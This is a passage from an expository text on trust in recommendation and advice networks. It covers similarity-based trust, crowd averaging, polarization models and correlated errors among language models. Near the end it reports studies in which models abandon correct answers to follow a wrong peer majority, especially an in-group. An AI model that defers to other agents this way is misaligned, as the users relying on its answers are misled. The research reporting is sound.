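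Suppose a third of Ada's advisers have an ω of 0.6, a third have 0, and a third have −0.6. At β = 2, their respective weights are 4, 1 and 0.25.

| Choice sensitivity, β | Chance of following an adviser at 0.6 | Expected Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.56 |

No value of β takes Φ above 0.6, because Ada can't do better than always following her most similar advisers.

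That limit matters when tastes are varied. With ten options per category, five of them liked, there are 252 possible profiles. If 100 agents drew theirs at random, about two thirds would share their profile with nobody. An agent would have about ten advisers at the next best ω, 0.6, but also about forty at 0.2 and forty at −0.2. For an agent with no exact match or exact opposite, the formula gives a Φ of only 0.23 at β = 2 and 0.41 at β = 4. Ada is less likely to follow any single adviser at 0.2 or −0.2 than one at 0.6, but there are so many of them that Ada often follows one.

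### Majorities and minorities

Walter and colleagues simulated agents with two opposite preference profiles and varied the share, n, who had the more common one. Without trust, agents follow random tips. A member of the majority gets a good tip with probability n, for an average rating of 2n − 1, while a member of the minority averages −(2n − 1). Averaged over all agents, performance is therefore (2n − 1)².

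| Majority's share | Majority's average rating | Minority's average rating | Φ without trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The overall figure improves as the minority shrinks, even though each remaining member does worse. At 90%, members of the minority would do much better choosing products at random, which would give them an average of 0.

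With trust, Φ stayed close to its maximum as the mix changed. At a 90% majority, a perfect trust network would raise the average rating of majority members from 0.8 to 1 and that of minority members from −0.8 to 1. Each minority member gains nine times as much, but the majority is nine times as large, so each group accounts for half of the rise in Φ. The split is equal for every value of n.

This benefit depends on whether minority members can reach one another through agents who share their tastes. In the simulations, the minority became disconnected when it fell to 10% of the population, and its choices got worse. Φ would barely reflect this decline. If all ten minority agents in a population of 100 fell from 1 to −0.8 while the others stayed at 1, Φ would still be 0.82.

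A random recommendation is also a weak baseline here. If each category has two options and agents always took the more commonly recommended one, Φ would be about 2n − 1, or 0.8 at a 90% majority. Trust would then add only 0.2 to the average. But every minority agent would score −1 under this rule, so the case for trust in a mostly uniform population rests almost entirely on its benefit to agents with unusual tastes.

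Walter and colleagues also compared two, four and six equally common profiles. At the same density, performance fell as the number of profiles rose, and it dropped dramatically when each category had only one expert of each profile. The formula doesn't predict this. It gives a Φ of 1 whenever β is above 0, however many profiles there are, because an agent with the same profile has an ω of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. The formula assumes that agents with the same profile can reach one another, which requires a denser network when the groups are smaller.

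The formula is also inaccurate for mixed populations because it pools all pairs of askers and advisers. Suppose half of the agents have mainstream tastes, with an ω of 0.6 among themselves. The other half have an ω of 0.2 among themselves, and ω between the halves is −0.2. If every agent hears equally from both halves, at β = 2 the mainstream agents average 0.49 and the others 0.08, so Φ is 0.28. The pooled formula gives 0.36, which is too high because it is calculated as if agents with poor advisers could choose from other agents' good ones.

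### How varied real tastes are

Two equal and opposite camps are an extreme case, in which the crowd's opinion is worthless and finding the right advisers helps enormously. In *The Structure of Social Influence in Recommender Networks* (2020), Analytis, Barkoczi and colleagues analysed existing data on six kinds of taste. They correlated each person's ratings with everyone else's, then calculated the average and standard deviation (the dispersion) of those correlations for each person. The table compares the averages with the values that follow from the model's profiles.

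| Population | Average similarity | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Model with two equal, opposite profiles | 0 | 1 |
| Model with six equal profiles | 0 | 0.58 |
| Visual art | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Interior architecture | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Landscapes | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Four of the six groups had fewer than 25 people, so their figures are rough. But in all six, people agreed with one another more on average than the model's agents do, and similarity varied far less from pair to pair. Both differences strengthen the case for following the crowd rather than a similar adviser. The second also makes similar advisers much harder to identify.

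### When a newcomer should follow the crowd

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, tested this with 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. They divided them randomly into communities of 250. For each person, they used between 5 and 75 jokes to measure similarity to the rest of the community, then tried to predict the person's preferences among 25 other jokes. Each strategy's score was the share of pairs in which it picked the joke the person had rated higher, so guessing would score 50%.

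The strategies ranged from averaging everybody's ratings to copying the most similar person. The intermediate strategies were averaging the ratings of the ten most similar people, averaging the ratings of everyone with a positive correlation, and weighting everyone's ratings by similarity.

When people had only a few jokes in common, the best strategies were to average the opinions of the whole crowd or of everyone whose taste correlated positively with their own. At the lowest level of experience, one of these two was best for more than 80% of people. Weighting people by similarity and averaging the ten most similar people both overtook the whole-crowd average after about 15 jokes. Weighting by similarity overtook the positive-correlation average after about 20 jokes, and averaging the ten most similar people did so after 35. At 75 jokes, the two simple averages were best for only 10% of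 people.

Copying the most similar person almost never worked best, at any level of experience, largely because similarity is hard to measure from a few ratings. When two people with unrelated tastes have rated only five of the same jokes, their ratings will often correlate strongly by luck. In a community of 250, about five people would correlate with any given member above 0.9 by chance alone, so that member's closest match is probably just the luckiest one. With 25 jokes, chance still moves each correlation by about 0.2 up or down, more than the 0.13 by which people's correlations typically differ.

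One shared rating is enough in the two-profile model. Real newcomers need much more evidence, and they need it about each possible adviser.

When to switch from averaging the crowd to relying on similar people also depends on a person's tastes. Averaging the crowd predicted more than 70% of choices correctly for people with the most mainstream tastes, and some of them never did better by using similarity. For people whose tastes ran against the majority's, averaging the crowd did worse than chance. They could gain by consulting the ten people most similar to them, even with little experience.

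Newcomers don't know in advance whether they share the crowd's tastes. Most people's tastes correlate positively with the crowd's, so it is sensible for newcomers to start by following the crowd and then check whether they like what it likes. This is easier than finding the most similar person, because it takes one comparison instead of 249 and makes a chance match less likely.

The 2008 model has no equivalent of averaging everyone's opinions. A new agent trusts everyone at 0.5 and follows a random tip. In the joke data, copying one random person was right only about 54% of the time. Averaging works better because individual quirks cancel out. A trust-based system for people should probably start with the average and give more weight to personal trust scores as they accumulate. If people already associate mostly with others like themselves, as Analytis and colleagues point out, they may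 need even more experience before following the most similar people beats using the average, because the remaining differences are small.

### Similar amateurs or consistent critics

People can compare themselves with some advisers more easily than with others. In *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) combined ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines from 14 professional critics or publications and 120 amateurs. They predicted each person's ratings from those of the most similar others and scored the predictions on pairs of wines.

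Most amateurs' highest correlations were with other amateurs. Yet predictions for amateurs were more than three percentage points better, on average, when they came from similar critics than when they came from similar amateurs. Even the single most similar critic did over one point better than a group of similar amateurs. (There were exceptions, and for some people amateurs were the better guides.)

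Consistency is part of the explanation. The average correlation was 0.60 between critics, 0.27 between amateurs, and 0.36 between a critic and an amateur, so an amateur was typically closer to a critic than to another amateur.

The critics had also rated far more wines, 53% of the list on average against 4.7% for amateurs. If people picked wines at random, two amateurs would have about four in common, while an amateur and a critic would have about 50. The real overlap between amateurs is probably larger, since many people buy the same well-known wines, but an amateur's similarity to a critic is still based on much more evidence. An amateur may therefore have better reason to trust a critic with a correlation of 0.5 than another amateur with a correlation of 0.8.

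Adding amateurs to the critics improved predictions slightly when the method consulted at least five people. With fewer than five, adding amateurs made predictions worse because the method tended to choose those who only appeared similar.

Wine may favour critics more than most subjects do, because tasting enough bottles to become a useful adviser is expensive. Analytis and colleagues cite an earlier study of films in which amateurs from a large database did slightly better than a selection of critics. Some wine drinkers may also have read the critics before giving their own ratings, which would make the critics look more representative than they are.

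### Who ends up with influence

When everyone looks for similar advisers, some people get chosen much more than others. Analytis and colleagues (2020) linked each person to the k people with the most similar tastes and measured each person's influence by how heavily others relied on them.

The most influential people usually had mainstream tastes and high dispersion. Such a person agrees with most people to some extent and with some very closely, and so appears on many short lists. Someone who agrees moderately with everyone has less influence when k is small, because each asker can find someone whose tastes are slightly closer.

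The same people also received the best recommendations. In the data on jokes and faces, accuracy could differ by up to 30 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served people. Few others consult people with unusual tastes, who also get worse advice.

Analytis and colleagues measured inequality of influence with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal influence and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. The average coefficient across the six domains was 0.43 when each person consulted five others and 0.53 when each consulted two. When everyone consulted everyone else and weighted them by similarity, it was 0.23, but it rose to 0.70 when the weights strongly favoured the most similar people. Greater choice sensitivity should have a similar effect in a trust network. So opinion leaders can emerge even if nobody tries to follow the crowd, and the more selective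 people are, the fewer leaders there will be.

### Does declared trust follow similarity?

The 2008 model ties trust to similar preferences by design, because an agent's trust in another grows only when it likes the other's recommendations. People who declare on a website that they trust someone may have other reasons, such as friendship or the person's good writing or reputation for honesty.

*Investigating interactions of trust and interest similarity* (Ziegler and Golbeck, 2007) presents two ways of measuring the correlation between trust and shared interests and applies them to two working online systems. Walter and colleagues cite research reporting such a correlation and suggest that their model might explain it. The Epinions comparison described earlier gives some indirect support for the correlation, because lists based on trusted people matched a user's own reviews better than the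 site-wide list did.

However, a correlation between trust and shared preferences can't show which came first. Ada may trust Ben because they like the same things, or she may have come to like certain things because she trusted Ben and he recommended them. In the second case, their past agreement would overstate how well Ben's advice suited her original preferences. The 2008 model excludes the second case because its agents' preferences never change.

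Declared trust is still useful when ratings are scarce, and Massa and Avesani propose using it in place of similarity. If a newcomer names one trusted reviewer, a system has a basis for recommendations before the newcomer has rated anything. But that link should probably count for less as evidence about the newcomer's tastes accumulates, because the newcomer may have named a friend who likes completely different things.

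### Moving towards similar agents

People with unusual tastes may have no similar contacts, even if they can judge similarity well. *The Role of Taste Affinity in Agent-Based Models for Social Recommendation* (Cimini, Zeng and colleagues, 2013) simulates a news network in which users look for better sources. Each user follows ten others, called leaders. When a user likes a story, it goes to their followers, who pass it on if they like it too. At regular intervals, users compare past ratings and replace their least similar leader if they find someone more similar. They look mostly among their leaders' leaders and their own followers, but 10% of the time they consider a random user.

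This search is more directed than the rewiring in the 2008 model, where agents replaced distrusted neighbours at random. A random link gives a member of a 10% minority about a one in ten chance of reaching a like-minded agent. Once the member has found one, that agent's contacts are a better place to look. But the search requires users to share their past ratings.

In the first simulation, each of 3,003 users was interested in a different set of six topics out of 14. A follower therefore differed from even the closest possible leader on two topics, with one interest swapped for another. With a simple measure of agreement, followers ended up differing from their leaders on an average of 2.05 topics, almost the minimum. Users liked 45.8% of the stories recommended to them, compared with 15.6% for random recommendations.

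In a second simulation, some users had broader interests than others. Simple agreement still found the leaders with the closest tastes, but some other measures led to recommendations that users liked more often, and by a wider margin than in the first simulation. To see why, suppose Ada likes 50 out of 100 boxes. Ben likes only 20, all of which Ada likes. Cleo likes 80, including all of Ada's 50. Ada agrees with each of them on 70 boxes, so ω is 0.4 for both. But she would like everything Ben recommends and only 50 of the 80 boxes Cleo recommends, or 62.5%.

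Although similarity is symmetric, two agents may not benefit equally from each other's advice. Ada's trust scores would reflect this difference because they depend only on the tips she follows, so she would come to trust Ben much more than Cleo. In this respect, a trust score is better than the ω it is supposed to approximate. The problem doesn't arise in the 2008 model, where every agent likes half of the options.

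Cimini and colleagues tried a measure that takes the share of a leader's likes that the follower also likes and subtracts the share that the follower dislikes. This favours demanding leaders like Ben. In the second simulation, it raised the share of recommended stories that users liked from 61.5% to 66.3%, compared with 29.6% for random recommendations. However, the share of stories users would have liked that actually reached them fell from 21.9% to 19.3%.

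The gain looked much larger on real film ratings. The share of good recommendations rose from 76.2% to 96.1% on Netflix data and from 77.7% to 88.1% on data from the film site MovieLens. These figures are probably too optimistic. Cimini and colleagues describe using the same ratings to choose each user's leaders and to score the recommendations, and their measure for choosing leaders captures nearly the same thing as the score. The simulations are a fairer test because new stories keep arriving, and they showed a gain of about five points.

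Favouring demanding leaders can also waste other users' knowledge. With a close variant of the measure, users liked 66.7% of recommended stories, but 38.9% of users had no followers, compared with 0.6% under simple agreement. Most of the users without followers had broad interests, and the stories they found reached no one else.

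## Trusting similar agents when there is a right answer

When a question has a right answer, an adviser's agreement with Ada is only indirect evidence that the adviser is good. It can also mislead her, since two people can agree by making the same mistake.

This hardly matters when Ada learns the truth quickly. If a box lets grease through, she finds out within a day and can adjust her trust. But she may never find out whether a box is recyclable, as its maker claims. Without that feedback, the obvious way to rate advisers is to count how often they agree with her.

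### How agreement can favour the worse adviser

Suppose Ada is right about whether a box is recyclable 70% of the time. Cleo is right 80% of the time and judges independently of Ada. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Ben copies Ada's opinion half the time and judges independently the other half. Ada's opinions and Ben's independent judgments are each right 70% of the time, so Ben is also right 70% of the time overall. His independent judgments agree with Ada's opinions 58% of the time, so his overall agreement rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79.

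If Ada uses these rates as trust scores, she trusts Ben at 0.79 and Cleo at 0.62. Under the 2008 choice rule with β = 2, she follows Ben 70% of the time, although Cleo is the better adviser. Ben could have much the same record without copying on purpose, if the same green logo had misled both him and Ada.

Shared errors do even more harm when Ada combines several opinions. A majority of three independent agents, each right 70% of the time, is right 78.4% of the time. If the three share all their errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. If Ada takes a majority vote with two independent advisers as good as Cleo, she is right 86.4% of the time, compared with only 72.1% with two advisers like Ben, who each copy her half the time.

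Ada could notice that something is wrong with Ben's record. If she knows that she is right 70% of the time, she can work backwards from an independent adviser's agreement rate to the adviser's accuracy:

accuracy = (agreement rate − 0.3) / 0.4

This gives 0.8 for Cleo, which is correct, and 1.225 for Ben, which is impossible. Even a perfect independent adviser would agree with Ada only 70% of the time, because they would disagree whenever she was wrong. Ben agrees with her more often than that, so Ada should suspect that they share errors. But this only works if she knows her own accuracy. If she thinks she is right 85% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.91 for Ben and 0.67 for Cleo.

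Ada can also use her confidence as a clue. Suppose she feels sure half the time. When she feels sure, she is right 90% of the time, and otherwise she guesses.

| | Cleo (right 80% of the time) | Ben (right 70% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with Ada when she is sure | 74% | 83% |
| Agrees with Ada when she is guessing | 50% | 75% |
| Agrees with Ada overall | 62% | 79% |

When Ada guesses between two answers, an independent adviser agrees with her half the time, no matter how accurate the adviser is. Ben agrees with 75% of her guesses, so he must either be copying her or favoring the same answers for the same reasons.

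### How people rate advisers without feedback

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) tested whether people make this mistake. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more, and rated their confidence. A virtual adviser then gave an opinion, and the participants made a final decision. Half heard a tone whenever their final decision was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual decisions. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answer was right about 70% of the time. They measured trust by asking for ratings and recording how much each adviser changed people's confidence.

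In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. People trusted advisers who were right 80% of the time more than those who were right 60% of the time, and feedback made no significant difference. Among participants without feedback, the more accurate advisers influenced answers more, although the effect on ratings alone fell just short of statistical significance. Agreement is a reasonable guide to accuracy here because an independent adviser who is right more often also agrees more often with anyone who does better than chance.

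The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement by controlling when each adviser agreed.

| Adviser | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80%, agreed 80% | 93% | 50% |
| Right 80%, agreed 60% | 79% | 17% |
| Right 60%, agreed 80% | 79% | 83% |
| Right 60%, agreed 60% | 64% | 50% |

The third adviser, an extreme version of Ben, agreed with participants slightly more often when they were wrong, so agreement should have made them a little less confident.

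Without feedback, participants' ratings of an adviser depended on how often the adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on their final answers, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered most. People still gave extra trust to advisers who agreed with them, although the feedback gave them no reason to.

Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their confidence as a substitute for feedback. If someone is 80% sure and an adviser disagrees, the adviser has only a 20% chance of being right, so trust should fall. If they are guessing, a disagreement is little evidence about the adviser. This could explain why participants' answers partly reflected advisers' accuracy even without feedback, since accurate advisers agreed more often with the answers people were sure of.

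A third experiment tested this idea on 48 people with three advisers who had the same accuracy and the same overall agreement rate. When a participant's first answer was right, the first adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if unsure. The second did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time in both cases. People without feedback trusted the first adviser most, although the lead over the second was not statistically significant. People with feedback trusted the first adviser least and preferred the second, who agreed more often when they were right but unsure, which is when support is most useful.

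### Groups that learn from agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated a network of agents that repeatedly chose between two answers. After each decision, an agent consulted a partner and moved its trust in that partner a tenth of the way towards its latest evidence of the partner's accuracy. The agent judged that accuracy against either the true answer or its own opinion.

When errors were independent, agents came to trust the more accurate members of the population without any feedback. Less accurate agents were worse at telling good partners from bad ones, because how often they agree with an adviser depends less on the adviser's accuracy. Under the agreement formula, if an adviser's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, the adviser agrees four points more often with an agent who is right 70% of the time, but only one point more often with an agent who is right 55% of the time.

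The researchers then gave half of the agents a bias towards A and the other half a bias towards B. Both groups were equally accurate, so agents had no good reason to prefer either. With regular feedback, agents trusted both groups about equally. As feedback became rarer, they increasingly trusted those who shared their bias, especially when the evidence was weak and the bias decided more of their answers.

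In another version, agents could revise their biases. If they always got feedback, the biases soon disappeared. They also disappeared without feedback if agents chose partners at random and gave everyone's opinion full weight. But when agents chose partners according to trust, some bias could persist even with feedback on 80% of decisions. With feedback on fewer than about 40%, the biases could grow until one group almost always expected A and the other B. Each agent mostly consulted partners with the same bias, took their agreement as confirmation, and then trusted them more.

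### Discounting evidence by distance in belief

Agents might avoid this by sharing evidence instead of opinions. If Ben reports that seven out of ten boxes held out grease, that result means the same whatever he believes. But it only helps people who trust his report. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) showed that distrust can still split a group permanently. The paper was motivated by disputes such as the one over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors who all want to help patients dismiss one another's findings about long courses of antibiotics.

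In their model, agents choose between an old option that succeeds half the time and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse, but is in fact better. Each agent's belief is the probability it assigns to the new option being better. Agents with beliefs above 0.5 test the new option in each round, while those below 0.5 stay with the old one, which gives them no new evidence. All agents see each other's results. If they fully trusted these results, the group would always end in agreement, usually on the better option.

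Instead, agents discount results from others whose beliefs differ from their own. If d is the distance between two agents' beliefs, the listener gives the other's report this probability of being true:

1 − min(1, dm) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability the listener gave that result beforehand, and m is a multiplier that sets how quickly trust falls with distance. The listener then applies Jeffrey's rule, a standard method for learning from uncertain evidence. It averages the beliefs it would hold if the report were true and if it were false, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that case is. As a result, the listener moves a fraction 1 − dm of the way to the belief it would reach if it fully trusted the report, and it doesn't move once dm reaches 1.

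Suppose a new kind of card keeps out grease in either 60% or 40% of tests, and m is 2. Ben's belief that it is the better card is 0.6, Cleo's is 0.3 and Dan's is 0.2. Ben tests ten boxes and seven hold.

| | Belief before | Belief with full trust in the result | Share of the way moved | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.88 | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cleo | 0.30 | 0.68 | 40% | 0.45 |
| Dan | 0.20 | 0.56 | 20% | 0.27 |

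All three now think better of the new card, but their beliefs are further apart. Cleo will move only 14% of the way after Ben's next result. Dan's belief is now 0.61 away from Ben's, so he ignores Ben completely, and he won't test the card himself because he still prefers the old one. Cleo has the best chance of persuading him, because if Cleo's belief rises just above 0.5, Cleo will start testing the card while still close enough for Dan to listen. O'Connor and Weatherall similarly suggest that a neutral group of researchers should review the evidence on Lyme disease, since both sides might trust people whose views are closer to their own.

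They ran the model with 2 to 20 agents and many combinations of settings. Half of all runs ended in a stable split, 40% in agreement on the better option and 10% in agreement on the worse one. These shares depend on which settings they happened to include, and a run counted as split even if only one agent held out. The effect of the multiplier is more informative:

- At m = 0, agents trust all evidence fully and a split can't last.
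- At m = 1, agents still reach agreement, but typically take two or three times as long.
- Just above 1, only extreme sceptics get stuck. At m = 1.1, an agent at 0.04 ignores one at 0.99.
- As m rises towards 3, splits become more common, and a larger share of agents end up preferring the worse option.

Other formulas for discounting gave similar results, as long as trust fell to zero beyond some distance. If distant agents kept even a little influence, the split wasn't permanent, though it could last a very long time. The damage was usually greater when agents treated a distant agent's report as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

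### Disagreements that spread to other subjects

People often judge one another on several subjects at once. Ada may stop listening to Dan about grease because she thinks he is wrong about recycling. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extended the model to two unrelated questions. They treated each agent's two beliefs as a point on a square and based trust on the straight-line distance between points.

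This produced factions. Two agents who disagreed about one question learned less from each other about both, so their beliefs on the second question tended to drift apart too. The questions were unrelated, but in all the settings tested, the two beliefs were more strongly correlated than in comparison runs where agents judged trust separately for each question. Chance determined which beliefs went together. Results were similar with three questions.

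Splits also became more likely, because agents had more to disagree about. Two beliefs can be at most 1 apart with one question but about 1.41 apart with two, so a stable split becomes possible once m exceeds about 0.71, instead of 1.

In another version, half of the agents began certain of one answer to the first question and half certain of the other. The two camps' beliefs were then always at least 1 apart, so with m at 1 or more, they ignored each other's evidence on the second question even if they initially agreed on it. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the first "belief" could equally be a group label, such as a political party, since it never changes and has no bearing on the second question.

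Agents can largely avoid such factions by keeping a separate trust score for each subject, as Jøsang's idea of scope requires. Weatherall and O'Connor also mention a more generous rule, in which agents base trust on the subject where their beliefs are closest. Ada and Dan could then keep learning from each other as long as they agreed on at least one subject.

### When distrust helps

All agents in these two models are honest and equally competent, so ignoring anyone's evidence throws away good information. Real advisers vary in honesty and competence. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which a biased agent tests only the worse option and gets inflated results. The other agents did better when they could give less weight to sources whose evidence looked implausible. In a model by Barrett and colleagues, agents learned from past success whom to consult, and the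 group often did very well.

Some distrust between honest agents can also help. In Weatherall and O'Connor's version with two existing camps, the share of true beliefs rose slightly as m went from 0 to about 0.71. At that level, all agents still influence one another and eventually agree, but they take longer. Weatherall and O'Connor think the delay keeps the group from settling too early on the wrong answer, a benefit Zollman had found in earlier models. A group that trusts all its evidence can give up on a good option after a run of bad luck, much as Ada can give up on a good adviser. Members who distrust the early results may keep testing that option.

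So a group benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough to produce more evidence, as long as it can eventually be resolved. In the model, that depends on whether trust ever drops to zero. Giving distant agents a small minimum weight would preserve some of the variety while leaving sceptics open to persuasion.

As an alternative, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest doubting sources whose evidence persistently differs from that of most others. This works in their model because most sources are sound. But if most sources share an error, the one that differs may be right.

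### Language models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are a concern for software agents because different language models often fail together, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Some of this agreement reflects the questions, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, and any mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figures.

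Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agent that picks the best available models as advisers may therefore get advice that is less independent than it seems.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version of trust by agreement, using one model as a judge and grading the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. This happens because the judge marks an answer correct when the other model shares its mistake, and marks it wrong when the other model is right and the judge is not. Ada makes the same two errors when she rates Ben and Cleo.

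Other researchers have measured the cost to groups that vote. A common formula converts n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

However many voters join, the number of effective independent votes never exceeds 1/r, where r is the average correlation between the voters' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this measure to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

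The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8% on the same test and beat the majority on two related tests. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings of ambiguous sentences.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on many of the questions the vote got wrong, a minority of models answered correctly. An agent that based its trust on agreement would have trusted those models less.

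Voting can also outperform the best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still did better together than any one of them alone. Identifying the best member also requires known answers. An agent without feedback can't tell which model scored 90.5%, so a majority vote may still be its safest choice.

Whether a larger group helps depends on the kind of error its members share. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on trick questions, which make up a fifth of the total. Each agent is then right 70% of the time overall. In a very large group, the majority gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trick question wrong, so its accuracy never gets much above 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that if shared causes make some questions harder but each voter is still more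 likely right than wrong, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows. If those causes push voters below 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which older GPT-4.1 models answered each question 50 times. When at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

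### Models that go along with the group

Agents that read one another's answers can also create shared errors. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. At first, four gave the right answer and three the wrong one, all with little confidence. After three rounds, the group had settled on the wrong answer because the agents kept repeating one plausible explanation. One agent went from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one.

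*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that wrong peers are more likely to mislead a model that started with the right answer than right peers are to correct a model that started with the wrong one. Exchanging answers can therefore make a group less accurate even when its members are right more than half the time.

Agents can be especially persuaded by agreement among members of their own group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers, all giving the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer. The "own group" and "other group" figures are averages over three ways of grouping: AI or human, model family, and an arbitrary division into blue and green.

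| Wrong majority | Answering directly | Reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The arbitrary blue and green labels had the largest effect on trust in outsiders. Models followed a wrong majority from the other colour only 4.2% of the time. When the models reasoned in writing first, they conformed about half as often, and most of the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

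When the models' own group was wrong and one outsider gave the right answer, the models followed their group even more often, 21.4% of the time. In classic experiments on people, by contrast, one ally who gives the right answer makes it much easier to resist a wrong majority. The models' response to dissent is a problem for mixed teams, because an outsider is the most likely to notice an error that a group shares.

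The majority was always wrong in these tests, so they don't show how often following the group would have helped. But a blue or green label doesn't indicate an agent's accuracy, and neither does its rate of agreement with others if they share the same errors. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends weighting agents by their record at the task, and checking claims when peers disagree instead of counting votes.

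### Choosing advisers who differ

If similar advisers share errors, Ada should want advisers who are good but different. It is hard to tell which differences matter, but using models from different families helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula above, three judges from one family count as about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families count as about 1.8.

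Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of correlated failure that agents could check without knowing the right answers. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together. Texts that share more patterns compress better together. They adjusted this measure for the characters each model uses, so that it mostly reflected the order of those characters.

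They then compared it with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks, after adjusting for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. Pairs with the most different text patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. How much the responses differed in meaning had almost no bearing on this agreement, so two models can express different opinions and still be prone to the same mistakes. The link with text patterns was consistent across benchmarks but weak (a correlation of about −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning), so it is more useful for assembling a varied group than for judging one adviser.

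Independent errors alone don't make an adviser useful, since an adviser who answers at random has them too. Ada also needs some evidence of accuracy, and even a modest amount of feedback on which answers were right is better than a long record of agreement. If she could check Ben's and Cleo's past answers to 100 questions, Cleo would have the higher score more than nine times out of ten. If she only counts how often they agree with her, more questions will make her more certain of the wrong conclusion, that Ben is the better adviser.

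## Dishonest advisers and fake identities

Every adviser in the 2008 model tells the truth. Walter and colleagues describe three kinds of agent that would behave differently. Random agents recommend options at random. Selfish agents give recommendations only to agents through which they have already received some. Malicious agents recommend options they would not use themselves. The researchers ask whether the system would become unusable above some share of such agents, but leave the answer to later work.

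The trust rule should cope fairly well with malicious agents of this kind, at least in a population with two opposite profiles. An agent that always recommends what it dislikes looks like an honest agent with the opposite tastes. Ada's trust in it falls to 0 if it shares her tastes, but she comes to trust it if its tastes are opposite to hers, because it then recommends what she likes. Random agents add noise, since half of their recommendations are good, and selfish agents make the network sparser than it looks. But none of these agents changes its behaviour to exploit the trust rule, as a competent cheat would.

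### Four ways to cheat

Suppose an adviser called Kit earns a commission whenever a bakery buys from Redhill, whose boxes leak. Kit could try any of these:

1. False ratings: Kit tells Ada that Redhill's boxes are good.
2. Collusion: Kit and several other real advisers agree to tell the same lie or to praise one another.
3. Betrayal: Kit gives good advice for months, then uses Ada's trust to sell her a year's supply of bad boxes.
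4. Sybil attack: Kit creates many fake identities that vouch for one another and for Redhill.

If Ada can test the boxes, one false rating leads her to make a bad purchase, and Kit loses some trust. Lies are harder to deter when nobody can check them. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, describes a method called peer prediction, which scores each rater by how well their report predicts another rater's report. In Loiseau's example, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality. Customers have a good experience 85% of the time with a high-quality product and 45% of the time with a low-quality one. One good report raises the chance of a good report from the next customer from 65% to 71%, and one bad report lowers it to 54%. A rater's score is the logarithm of the probability of the other rater's actual report, given their own. If everyone else is honest, honesty gives the best expected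 score.

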